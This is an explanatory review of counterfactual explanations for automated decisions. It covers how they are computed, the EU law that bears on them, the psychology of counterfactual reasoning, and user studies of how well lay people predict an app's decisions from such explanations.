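# Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions: how lay people and domain experts understand them, and how they affect reliance on AI advice

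## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what counts as understanding it?

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to an automated system would have had to differ for the system to give a different output. For example, when a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank can tell the applicant, "If you had asked for £17,000 instead of £20,000, we would have approved the loan." The explanation does not describe how the system works.

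Lenders, hospitals and some courts now use machine-learning models fitted to past cases. Such a model may have thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them why the model made a particular decision. The field of explainable AI tries to supply reasons, and counterfactuals are among the most popular kinds of explanation it has produced. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of methods for generating them at over 100.

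Most of these methods derive from a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argued that an explanation could be useful to a person without revealing anything about the model's internals. Its central idea came from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed "if" statements by asking what holds in the closest possible world where the "if" part is true. In the paper's example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

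### The nearest input with a different answer

Here x is the real input (an income and a loan amount), f(x) is the model's output, and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. Many inputs x′ satisfy f(x′) = y′. The counterfactual explanation is the one nearest to x, according to some distance d(x, x′). *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) expresses the same definition as a constrained minimum, choosing from all the inputs the model would approve the one that differs least from the applicant's own.

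A lender with a very simple model makes this concrete. The model computes

0.04 × income − 0.10 × loan + 0.5

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and approves if the result is at least 0. An applicant earns 30 and asks for 20. Her score is 1.2 − 2.0 + 0.5 = −0.3, so the lender refuses. She was short by 0.3. Every thousand she doesn't borrow adds 0.10, so borrowing 3 less would have been enough. Every extra thousand of income adds 0.04, so earning 7.5 more would also have been enough.

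Both statements are true, and the lender has to choose between them. Measured in thousands, the loan change is smaller, at 3 against 7.5 for income. But incomes usually vary more between applicants than loan requests do, so a change of 7.5 in income may be more ordinary than a change of 3 in the loan. Suppose the typical spread is 5 for loans and 15 for incomes. Dividing each change by its spread gives 3/5 = 0.6 for the loan and 7.5/15 = 0.5 for income, so the income change is now smaller. If the lender reports the smaller change, the explanation the applicant receives depends on the scale used, even when she and the model stay the same.

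Wachter and colleagues recommend a scaling of this sort as a first choice. Their distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the features and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the people in the data from the median value of that feature. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which makes them easier to put into a sentence. Squaring the differences spreads the change around. For the applicant above, with the same spreads, the nearest approved input by squared distance has her earning about 4.4 more and borrowing about 1.2 less, which is correct and rather awkward to say over the telephone.

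No one can solve a large neural network by hand like this, so Wachter and colleagues search. They keep the model's weights fixed and look for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes distance from the real person's data. They solve for x′, raise λ to increase the penalty for missing the output, and solve again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Training a model works in much the same way, except that it adjusts the weights and keeps the data fixed. Because the search can get stuck at a poor solution, they restart it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals for the same person.

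The choice of distance matters with real data too. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network (941 weights) to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted a below-average result for one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. They then searched for values that would have produced an average result. With plain squared differences and race restricted to the two values in the data, the search returned a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. When they adjusted the differences for the spread of each feature, it returned 3.4 and 33.4. The first answer is useless because a grade average of 5.3 is outside any sensible range. Both answers also changed the student's race to white.

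Some researchers question whether a counterfactual should be the nearest input that changes the decision. The nearest approved input lies just across the decision boundary, where there may be no real applicants. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a second group of methods, which accept a larger change to get an x′ that resembles people in the data. The problem is worse for images, because a change too small for people to see can flip the label. Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations, and Wachter and colleagues concede that searching for one is the same as searching for a counterfactual. People don't seem to look for the smallest change either. When Delaney and colleagues asked participants to explain a misclassified image by editing it, the participants made larger, more meaningful edits than the nearest-change algorithm did.

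A decision can have several counterfactual explanations, so someone must also choose how many to give. Pawelczyk and colleagues reproduce a stylised credit refusal with three remedies: going from five credit cards to three, cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings and a retirement account. An applicant told only about the credit cards has a correct explanation but may not learn of the easiest remedy.

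### How far one true statement reaches

Suppose the applicant who was refused a loan tells her brother that the lender would have approved a loan of 17. He earns 25, asks for 17, and scores 1.0 − 1.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, so the lender refuses him. He would have had to ask for 15 or less.

The statement was true of her with her income held at 30. Wachter and colleagues' definition includes the condition that all other variables stay constant, but a short sentence to a customer usually drops it.

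The brother needed the decision boundary, the line between inputs that the model approves and inputs that it refuses. For this lender, the largest approved loan is 5 plus 0.4 times income. "17 at an income of 30" is one point on that line, and "an income of 37.5 at a loan of 20" is another. A person who hears both and knows that the boundary is straight can work out the whole policy, since the difference in loans, 3, divided by the difference in incomes, 7.5, gives the 0.4. It seems optimistic to expect applicants to do this. They also can't learn from either sentence that the boundary is straight, and in a neural network it generally isn't.

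### The same refusal in other forms

Counterfactuals compete with other kinds of explanation, and most experiments compare at least two. The lender could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

| Form | What the lender tells the applicant |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | "If you had asked for £17,000, we would have approved the loan." |
| Causal explanation | "We refused because you asked for a large amount." |
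| Rule explanation | "We refuse anyone who earns £35,000 or less and asks for £20,000 or more." |
| Feature attribution | "Compared with an average applicant, your loan request moved your score by −0.5 and your income moved it by −0.4." |
| Semifactual explanation | "Even if you had earned £35,000, we would have refused." |

The causal explanation identifies the input that mattered but not the level at which it became too high, so the applicant cannot tell whether 19 would have passed. In experiments comparing the two kinds of explanation, researchers give the "because" statement the same content as the counterfactual, so that any difference in how people respond comes from the explanation's form.

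A rule covers more people than the applicant, because the lender refuses everyone who meets its conditions. Neither the counterfactual nor the causal statement provides this information. The rule doesn't determine the outcome for anyone else. The brother, with his income of 25 and request for 17, falls outside the rule above, but the lender still refuses him. A reader who takes "refuse if" to mean "refuse only if" will predict an approval. Wachter and colleagues make a related point about MYCIN, an early medical expert system, in which a rule identified a bacterium from its stain and shape. The rule doesn't imply that MYCIN would have failed to identify that bacterium if the shape had been different, since the program might have reached the same conclusion by another route.

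Feature attribution needs a point of comparison. The figures in the table assume an average applicant who earns 40 and borrows 15, and so scores 0.6. Subtracting 0.5 for the larger loan and 0.4 for the lower income gives −0.3. A different average applicant would give different figures. The table also ranks the loan first, although the nearest counterfactual on the scaled distance changed income, so the two methods can point an applicant to different features without either being wrong. The attributions also don't show her how much she would need to change either feature. For complicated models, attribution methods often fit a simple approximation around the case in question, and Wachter and colleagues doubt that non-experts can interpret these approximations. In their own tests, such approximations gave widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when the model had only one variable.

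From the semifactual, the applicant learns that 5 more in income would not have helped, but she doesn't learn what would have. Knowing this can save her some effort, and the semifactual is a fair way to defend a refusal that was not close.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual may cite a fact the applicant cannot change and omit one she could. They propose giving several counterfactuals, but each one makes the explanation longer, and brevity was a large part of its appeal.

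### What counts as understanding

An applicant can like an explanation without learning anything from it, so experimenters need to be clear about whether they are measuring liking, learning or something else.

Satisfaction is how clear, complete or useful a person rates the explanation. Self-reported trust is how much people say they trust the system, usually on a rating scale. Model understanding is what a person knows about how the system makes decisions, usually tested by asking them to predict its decisions on new cases. Reliance is acting on the system's advice, which experimenters measure from people's behaviour rather than their ratings.

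An explanation can easily raise satisfaction and trust while model understanding stays poor. Suppose the applicant reads "17 would have been enough", rates it very clear, and says she now trusts the lender more. But when asked what will happen to someone who earns 25 and wants 17, she wrongly answers that the lender will approve. An experimenter who used only the rating scales would have judged the explanation a success.

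Reliance is possible only when someone receives advice and can reject it. For example, suppose a loan officer sees the software's recommendation in 100 cases, and 80 of the recommendations are correct. If she follows them all, she makes 20 mistakes, all of them over-reliance (following advice that is wrong). If an explanation makes her warier and she rejects 20 recommendations roughly at random, on average 16 of those will have been correct. She then makes 16 mistakes of under-reliance (rejecting advice that is right) and still follows 16 wrong recommendations, for a total of 32 mistakes. An explanation that only raises or lowers her trust cannot help her much. It has to help her tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, and her overall rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show whether it did.

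In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) want researchers to judge explanations by the understanding that the intended audience gains, in preference to other measures. They also borrow a distinction between functional and structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding knows about the circuit and can apply that knowledge to other appliances. A counterfactual gives its reader a functional understanding of how one particular change would affect a decision. To find out whether readers can develop any structural understanding from it, researchers should test, case by case, whether they can predict the system's decisions.

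### Who is asking

The word "user" hides at least three different people.

One audience for counterfactual explanations is the person the decision is about. Wachter and colleagues wrote with this person in mind, and they list three things she may want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what she could change to get a better result next time. Researchers call the steps towards that better result recourse. By definition, a counterfactual only describes how the model behaves at one moment, so it doesn't guarantee that making the change will lead to a better result later.

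A professional who makes decisions with AI advice, such as a doctor or loan officer, needs to know whether to believe a particular output. She isn't trying to change the patient's age or the applicant's income, so a counterfactual helps her only indirectly. If the software would have reversed its recommendation over a detail she knows is irrelevant, she has a reason to distrust it. If the reversal looks sensible, she learns where the boundary between the two recommendations lies, but she still doesn't know whether it is in the right place. She is a domain expert, meaning someone with professional training in the field the decision concerns, but she may know no more about AI than a lay person.

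Auditors want to know how the system treats whole groups, and a single counterfactual can give them some evidence. In the law-school example, the search changed the black student's race, which shows that the network's prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part, since it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias than any explanation of single decisions.

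### Why institutions give such explanations

Interest in counterfactual explanations comes partly from European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such binding right, but that institutions should provide counterfactuals anyway, partly because a company can do so without revealing its algorithm.

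The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, in its judgment of 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation, and the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

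The press release says it "could in particular be appropriate" to inform people of the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual is therefore one suitable way to comply, but it is not required. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq goes slightly further and suggests that such an explanation may be sufficient in credit scoring. The Court does not consider merely communicating the algorithm concise and intelligible enough. That reasoning may not hold for an algorithm as short as the lender's above, which would tell a numerate applicant more than any single counterfactual. A company also cannot refuse to explain simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

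The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under Article 86, reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under this wording, a human may well have made the final decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not mention counterfactuals.

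It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* (ai-act-law.eu) gives the Act's general date of application as 2 August 2026, and Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave consumers that date for Article 86. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act and postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was not postponed, so on a plain reading the right has applied since August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that classify an Annex III system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

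### A claim with few tests behind it

Institutions that adopt counterfactuals for all these audiences assume that an explanation requiring no knowledge of the model's internals should suit lay people and experts alike. Sokol and Flach give a reason to doubt this. In their account, what people understand from an explanation depends on their background knowledge, and an explanation aimed at the wrong audience may be incomprehensible.

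Developers of counterfactual methods have mostly not tested them on users. Delaney and colleagues say that claims about which counterfactuals people find plausible rest largely on intuition. They cite a survey by Keane and colleagues in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactuals included any user evaluation (28%, though Delaney and colleagues print 31%). They also take a figure of 7% from the survey, which they describe in one place as the share of methods whose specific features had been tested on users, and in another as the share of papers that tested rival algorithms against each other. They add that many of the existing user studies had too few participants, unbalanced materials or unsuitable statistics.

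## How do people think about what would have happened otherwise?

Psychologists were studying how people understand sentences such as "if the car had been out of petrol, it would have stalled" decades before anyone wrote an algorithm to generate them. The most developed account comes from Ruth Byrne, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin. She builds on the theory of mental models, usually associated with Philip Johnson-Laird, which holds that people reason by picturing the situations a sentence allows and checking what is true in them, not by applying rules of logic to the words.

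### One possibility or two

Suppose someone says of a driver, "If she drank less than three units, she was under the limit." Three situations fit this sentence. She may have drunk less and been under the limit, or drunk more and been over it, or drunk more and been under it anyway, perhaps because she waited a few hours before driving. The sentence rules out only the possibility that she drank less and was still over.

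People rarely think through every possibility consistent with a counterfactual such as "If she had drunk less, she would have been under the limit." Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, argues that they begin with one, in which she drank less and was under the limit, and are at most vaguely aware of others. "Because she drank less, she was under the limit" also brings one situation to mind, but people understand it as fact rather than as something imagined.

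When people hear "If she had drunk less, she would have been under the limit", they think of two possibilities from the start. In the imagined one, she drank less and was under the limit. In the one the speaker takes to be true, she did not drink less and was over the limit. The listener also has to remember which of the two is real.

A listener who hears the counterfactual pictures both situations and can already conclude that the driver was over the limit, though nobody has said so. The listener then learns that the breath test did put her over. That matches the second situation, in which she did not drink less, so the listener concludes that she drank three units or more. Logicians call this step modus tollens. A listener who hears the plain sentence, "if she drank less, she was under", has pictured only a driver who is under the limit. The test result doesn't match, so this listener will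 say that nothing follows unless they go on to think of a situation they left out.

The theory predicts that people will draw more conclusions from a counterfactual than from a plain conditional, but only when those conclusions depend on the presupposed facts. It also predicts that counterfactuals will take more mental effort, because people have to keep two situations in mind instead of one.

### Testing the prediction

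In four experiments, Byrne and Tasso (1999), in *Deductive reasoning with factual, possible and counterfactual conditionals*, compared sentences like "If Linda had been in Dublin then Cathy would have been in Galway" with "If Linda was in Dublin then Cathy was in Galway". Nothing links Linda's location to Cathy's, so participants had to rely almost entirely on the wording. For inferences that depended on the presupposed case, participants drew more from sentences about possibilities than from sentences about facts.

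People also treat those presupposed facts as part of what the speaker meant. Byrne (2002) reviews work with Valerie Thompson in which participants judged the petrol sentence inconsistent with a car that did run out of petrol and stall, even though the two are logically consistent. In an older experiment she cites, people who heard counterfactuals and then took a surprise memory test believed they had been told outright that the car did not run out of petrol.

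A smaller study, *Counterfactual ‘only if’ conditionals*, measured how often participants accepted each of the four standard inferences. The table shows the percentages, using the drink-driving sentence as an example in place of the study's own materials.

| Inference | The listener learns | The listener concludes | Valid? | Plain "if" | Counterfactual "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | She drank less | She was under | Yes | 100% | 100% |
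| Affirming the consequent | She was under | She drank less | No | 67% | 67% |
| Modus tollens | She was over | She did not drink less | Yes | 79% | 71% |
| Denying the antecedent | She did not drink less | She was over | No | 63% | 84% |

The inferences in the top two rows depend on the imagined case, and the wording made no difference to how often participants accepted them, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that acceptance of denying the antecedent and modus tollens should rise. Denying the antecedent rose by 21 points, but modus tollens fell slightly. The researchers still took the results as support for the idea that people think of two possibilities. Byrne (2026) describes the rise in modus tollens as a large effect, but this study didn't find a rise. Participants already accepted modus tollens 79% of the time from the plain sentence, which left less room for a rise but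 doesn't explain a fall.

*Inferences From Counterfactual Threats and Promises* reports that people who read "if you had hit your sister, I would have grounded you" immediately inferred that the child did not hit her. From such threats and promises, people also drew the two inferences in the lower half of the table more often than the two in the upper half.

Byrne's 2002 review reports that people take longer to draw inferences from counterfactuals. Evcen and Wittenberg, in *Negation and Order Reversal Eases Processing in Counterfactuals*, attribute part of the difficulty to uncertainty about what the sentence refers to. A listener who hears "If there had been zebras, there would have been lions" learns which animals were absent but not which were there. "If there had been no zebras" makes clear that there were zebras, and participants processed that version more easily despite the extra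 negative.

### Watching people's eyes

Eye-tracking can show how people understand a counterfactual as they hear it. In one experiment that Byrne describes, participants heard a story in which a character says that if there had been roses in the shop, there would have been lilies. The screen showed four pictures: roses and lilies, the same flowers crossed out, carnations and poppies, and those crossed out. A camera recorded where participants looked every 50 milliseconds. When they heard "if there had been roses", they kept looking at the roses and lilies. Within a few hundred milliseconds of hearing "there would have been lilies", they looked at the crossed-out roses and lilies, then alternated between the two pictures. Participants who heard "if there are roses then there are lilies" tended to look only at the flowers that were not crossed out.

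These are averages, and participants differed a great deal in the three experiments with oranges and pears reported in *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals* (Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues, 2019). *Eyetracking results show how people comprehend counterfactual conditionals* reports that some people in these experiments looked at both pictures and others only at the affirmative one. The second group may have thought of the facts without looking at a picture of them. Or some people may hear "if there had been oranges" and think only about oranges, which would be a problem for any explanation that depends on their comparing two cases.

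Khemlani (2022), in *Orenes et al. on eyetracking causal and counterfactual negation*, reports two later experiments in which Isabel Orenes, Orlando Espino and Byrne compared counterfactuals with "because". Participants heard either "if she had arrived early, she would have bought roses" or "because she arrived early, she bought roses". The screen showed four printed phrases: roses, carnations, no roses, no carnations (Orenes, 2020). After "because", participants looked only at the words for what happened. After the counterfactual, they looked first at "roses" and then, for longer, at "no roses". When the story had already told them that she was choosing between roses and carnations, they looked mainly at the presupposed facts.

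### When "if" turns into "only if"

People picture these two situations but not a third, in which the driver drank more and was still under the limit. Someone who never considers the third will conclude that drinking less was the only way to pass, as if the sentence had been "she would have been under the limit *only if* she had drunk less".

Denying the antecedent is valid only on that stronger reading. Participants in the "only if" study accepted this inference 63% of the time from a plain "if", 79% of the time from a plain sentence containing "only if", and 84% of the time from a counterfactual "if". On this measure, people took the counterfactual as at least as restrictive as an explicit "only if". However, the explicit "only if" also raised acceptance of affirming the consequent, to 84%, while the counterfactual left it at 67%.

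The stronger reading is harmless when there is only one way to change the outcome. But the loan applicant in the previous section could have been approved either by asking for £17,000 instead of £20,000 or by earning £37,500. If she hears only about the smaller loan and takes it as the only way, she will wrongly predict that the lender will refuse a colleague who earns £37,500 and wants £20,000. She may also give up if she needs the full £20,000, even though a joint application with a second income might have succeeded.

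Mentioning another route to the outcome seems to help. *New research on factual and counterfactual conditionals* summarises Espino and Byrne's work on how people reason from a counterfactual when they have further conditions in mind. Bringing up an alternative way to reach the outcome made people less willing to deny the antecedent (to conclude that the outcome did not happen because the condition was not met). Bringing up an additional requirement made them less willing to draw modus tollens (to conclude that the condition was not met because the outcome did not happen), even though the presupposed facts should have encouraged it. These results support Wachter and colleagues' proposal to give several counterfactuals, on grounds they did not use, because a second counterfactual shows the reader that the first remedy was not the only one.

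### The probabilistic alternative

Many psychologists of reasoning think that mental models are the wrong starting point. Jonathan Evans and David Over propose that a person who hears "if p then q" supposes that p is true and then judges how likely q is, so their degree of belief in the conditional is the conditional probability P(q | p). They also hold that people consider one possibility at a time, whereas Byrne holds that they consider two. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater extend the idea to the four inferences, and suggest that people are more likely to draw a conclusion the more probable it is given what they have just learned.

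In an invented group of 100 drivers, 50 drank little and 50 drank a lot. Of those who drank little, 45 are under the limit, compared with 15 of those who drank a lot.

- Modus ponens: 45 of the 50 light drinkers are under, so 90%.
- Affirming the consequent: 45 of the 60 drivers under the limit drank little, so 75%.
- Modus tollens: 35 of the 40 drivers over the limit drank a lot, so 87.5%.
- Denying the antecedent: 35 of the 50 heavy drinkers are over, so 70%.

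This is an attractive explanation of why people accept the two invalid inferences so often. On this account, they accept them because the conclusions are quite likely to be true, not because they forget a possibility.

The account applies less clearly to counterfactuals, because the arithmetic is the same whether the speaker says "drank" or "had drunk". Any effect of the wording must come from a change in the listener's estimates. A natural suggestion is that listeners take "if she had drunk less" as a sign that she probably drank a lot. Suppose, then, that 20 of the 100 people are light drinkers and the pass rates in each group stay the same, so that 18 light drinkers and 24 heavy drinkers are under the limit. Modus tollens rises to 56 out of 58, or 97%. Affirming the consequent drops to 18 out of 42, or 43%. Denying the antecedent stays at 70%.

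Byrne's theory makes different predictions for two of these inferences. People should deny the antecedent more often and affirm the consequent as often as before. Both predictions held in the "only if" study, although its modus tollens figure fits neither account. A probabilistic account may explain the rise in denying the antecedent, because the wording could also change the estimated pass rate among heavy drinkers. But an account with so many adjustable estimates can fit almost any set of four percentages.

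The two sides also disagree about how people judge the probability of a conditional. Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2022), in *If and or*, propose that people start with the probability of the "then" part and adjust it for the effect of the "if" part. In the first group of drivers, 60 out of 100 are under the limit, so a person would start at 60% and raise the estimate after supposing that the driver drank little. Evans and Over's answer is 90%. Someone who adjusts too little would end up between 60% and 90%.

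Eye-tracking doesn't settle whether people think of one possibility at a time or two at once. A person can look at only one picture at a time, so we would expect their eyes to move back and forth between two pictures whether they hold both situations in mind or switch from one to the other.

A third group, including Steven Sloman and David Lagnado, thinks that people reason by changing one part of a causal model. Suppose a sprinkler puts out a small fire in a barn. When people are asked what would have happened if the sprinkler had failed, they imagine the sprinkler off and the fire still burning. They don't infer that there was no fire, as they might if they had walked in and seen a dry sprinkler. Byrne argues in 2026 that her findings on inference are harder to explain with either probabilities or causal models. But much of the evidence that people think about two possibilities comes from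 her and her co-authors, and the dispute continues.

### Causes and preventions

When people make up their own counterfactuals instead of interpreting ones they are given, they often mention something other than the cause.

Byrne's 2002 review concludes that people look for what covaries with an outcome when they name its causes, and for what could have prevented it when they think counterfactually. It describes a 1996 study by David Mandel and Darrin Lehman that used a story about a woman who drives home by a route she rarely takes and is injured when a drunk driver swerves into her lane. People named the drunk driver when asked for the cause, but when asked how things could have turned out differently, they said, "if only I'd driven home by my usual route." Drunk driving is associated with crashes in general, unlike taking an unusual route, but taking the usual route would have prevented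 this crash.

This fits poorly with the old philosophical idea that "A caused B" means roughly "without A, B would not have happened", which lawyers use as the but-for test. But counterfactuals do affect how causal an event seems. In another story from the same review, a taxi driver refuses to take a couple, who then die in an accident in their own car. People judged the refusal a cause of the deaths, but not when the taxi had an accident too. Semifactual thoughts, such as that the couple would have come to harm even if the driver had taken them, weaken a causal judgement much as "if only" thoughts strengthen it.

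Byrne (2026) proposes that people consider the same possibilities when they explain why something happened and when they imagine how it could have been avoided, but select from them differently. She and a colleague told participants about a friend who could win chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head within 30 seconds. The friend picks one of two sealed envelopes, gets a hard multiplication such as 67 × 83, and fails. When asked to complete her best explanation beginning "it wouldn't have happened if…", participants mostly said that she should have chosen the other envelope. When the explanation began "it happened because…", they mentioned the time limit, the lack of pen and paper or her poor mathematics as often as things within her control. The other envelope was an obvious alternative, so it was easy to imagine her choosing it, but her choice of envelope is a poor explanation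 of why she couldn't do the multiplication.

Without prompting, people tend to explain events by what caused them, not by what would have happened otherwise. Participants who wrote a diary entry about a set of fictional events, with no instruction to use either kind of explanation, gave far more causal explanations than counterfactual ones.

A person explaining an AI decision would often choose a different input for each of the two kinds of explanation. Experimenters who match the two for content therefore remove one of the largest differences between them.

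### Which events people undo

When people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they agree closely on what to change. They change unusual events more than routine ones, so after a fatal crash they think about the route if it was an unusual one. They also change things that someone could control. When a man gets home too late to save his dying wife, they think more about his stop for a beer than about the traffic jam that also delayed him. They have fewer "if only" thoughts if he stopped to see his elderly parents, because that is a social obligation. People often change actions more than failures to act, and they almost never change a law of nature.

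The order of events also affects which one people mentally undo, or imagine happening differently. They tend to undo the first event in a causal chain, but the last in a series of independent events. Suppose John and Michael each toss a coin, and both win $1,000 if the coins match. John gets heads, then Michael gets tails. Most people think "if only Michael had tossed heads", although a different toss by John would also have won them the money. They also expect Michael to feel guiltier. This preference disappeared when Byrne and her colleagues changed the story so that John first tossed tails, then had to toss again because of a technical hitch and got heads. The odds were the same, but John's toss now had a visible alternative, and people undid it as often as Michael's.

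Algorithms that search for the nearest input with a different output do not reflect these preferences unless a developer adds them. A loan applicant may think about the one payment she missed last spring, while the lender's software reports that a slightly longer time at her current address would have been enough to get the loan.

### Better and worse outcomes

Psychologists call a counterfactual upward when it describes a better outcome than the real one, as in "If I'd studied, I would have got an A", and downward when it describes a worse one, as in "If I hadn't crammed last night, I would have got only a C".

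Upward counterfactuals, which imagine a better outcome, help people prepare for next time. In one study in Byrne's 2002 review, pilots who had come close to an accident made effective plans to avoid another if they thought about what they themselves could have done better. Downward counterfactuals, which imagine a worse outcome, mostly make people feel better. People produce more upward counterfactuals, especially after failing at something, and turn to downward ones when they are in a good mood. Upward counterfactuals can hurt because comparing what happened with something better amplifies regret, especially after a near miss. For example, people expect a traveller who misses a flight by five minutes to be more upset than one who misses it by thirty.

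When a lender gives a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation, it is always upward, meaning that it describes a better outcome, and it may be upsetting to hear. Learning that the lender would have approved a request for £500 less is more useful than learning that it would have approved one for £15,000 less, but probably more annoying. An approved applicant could receive a downward counterfactual, which describes a worse outcome, for instance that the lender would have refused a request for £25,000. They would learn just as much about where the decision boundary lies.

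The tense of the sentence may matter too. Espino, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2020), in *Possibilities and the parallel meanings of factual and counterfactual conditionals*, analyse "if he is injured tomorrow, he will take some leave" as describing something that is still possible. A counterfactual describes something that was once possible but no longer is. An applicant who wants recourse needs to know what is still possible, and "if you had asked for £17,000" leaves her to work out whether the offer still stands.

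### One's own acts and a machine's decision

Almost all of these experiments concern everyday situations, such as exams, crashes, flower shops and missed flights, and participants draw on what they already know about them. Byrne reports that participants drew modus tollens twice as often from "if Bill is in Rio de Janeiro then he is in Brazil" as from "if Bill is in Brazil then he is not in Rio de Janeiro". The second inference would be that Bill is not in Brazil because he is in Rio, which anyone who knows where Rio is can reject. Few loan applicants know as much about credit models, so most would have no reason to doubt a wrong conclusion that a smaller loan was the only remedy.

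People who think "if only I'd left earlier" choose which event to change, usually one they could control. When a counterfactual explains an automated decision, the software chooses what to change, and the person can only accept or reject its choice. The person also wants to learn something different from what the inference tasks measure, which is how readily a listener infers the facts of the case from "if she had drunk less". A refused loan applicant already knows how much she asked for and that the lender said no. She wants to know what the lender would do with a different request, or with her brother's, and a task about petrol or roses cannot show whether a counterfactual helps her predict that.

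## Do counterfactual explanations help lay people predict an AI's decisions?

To test whether explanations teach people how a system decides, experimenters usually split the session into two parts. Participants first study a series of cases, each with the system's decision and an explanation of it. They then see new cases without decisions or explanations and predict what the system will decide. A refused loan applicant faces much the same task when her brother asks how much he could borrow. Different groups study the same cases but get different kinds of explanation, so if one group predicts better, the explanations are the likely reason.

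Much of the evidence on lay people comes from researchers at two Dublin universities, who based their experiments on an imaginary phone app that decides whether someone who has been drinking may drive.

### The drink-driving app

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) recruited 127 people online to test "SafeLimit", an app that classifies drinkers as over or under the legal limit. It uses five features: units drunk, body weight, length of the drinking session, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full. The app makes its decisions with the Widmark equation, a common formula for estimating blood alcohol, rather than machine learning.

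In the training phase, participants judged 40 drinkers as over or under the limit, or chose "don't know", and then saw the app's answer. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a matched causal explanation, "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." A control group read only that John was over the limit. In the testing phase, everyone judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations. They then filled in two eight-item questionnaires, one on their satisfaction with the explanations and one on their trust in the app, each scored from 8 to 40.

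| Group | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The percentages cover both phases, because the differences between the groups were about the same in each. Guessing at random would score about 50%. The counterfactual group beat the control group by 4.6 percentage points, or roughly four more correct answers out of 80, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003). It beat the causal group by 2.2 points, or fewer than two answers, which could easily be due to chance (p = .245).

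In the questionnaires, however, participants rated counterfactuals as much more satisfying than causal explanations and reported more trust in the app. The control group's ratings fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. Warren and colleagues describe the results as a dissociation between subjective and objective measures. They raise the ethical concern that an explanation could make people feel better about an app without giving them any insight into how it works.

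How far the result supports that worry depends on the comparison. Dividing each difference by the typical spread of scores within the groups puts accuracy and ratings on a common scale:

| Advantage of counterfactuals over | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| No explanation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

These figures are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Warren and colleagues report 0.22 for accuracy against the control group, which does not match the means and standard deviations beside it. Counterfactuals improved ratings far more than accuracy when compared with causal explanations, but they improved accuracy more than ratings when compared with no explanation. The second result is the opposite of the worry that counterfactuals improve ratings more than accuracy.

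So much of the gap comes from how little people liked the causal explanations, and they had some reason. The screen already showed that John drank 4 units, so "because he drank 4 units" told them only that this was the feature to look at. The counterfactual also told them that John would have passed with 3 units. In effect, its readers got a second solved case for every one they studied, making 80 in the training phase compared with 40 for the other groups. It is a little surprising that this gave them such a small advantage.

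Participants in all three groups also improved with practice, scoring higher in the testing phase than in the training phase, and the control group improved about as much as the others. The scoring complicates the comparison with the control group, because a "don't know" counted as a wrong answer, whereas a guess is right half the time. Explanations could therefore raise a group's score just by making people more willing to guess.

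Greta Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), adds two more drink-driving experiments, with 136 and 211 people. She concludes from all three that counterfactuals "slightly improve upon" causal explanations and that users prefer counterfactuals.

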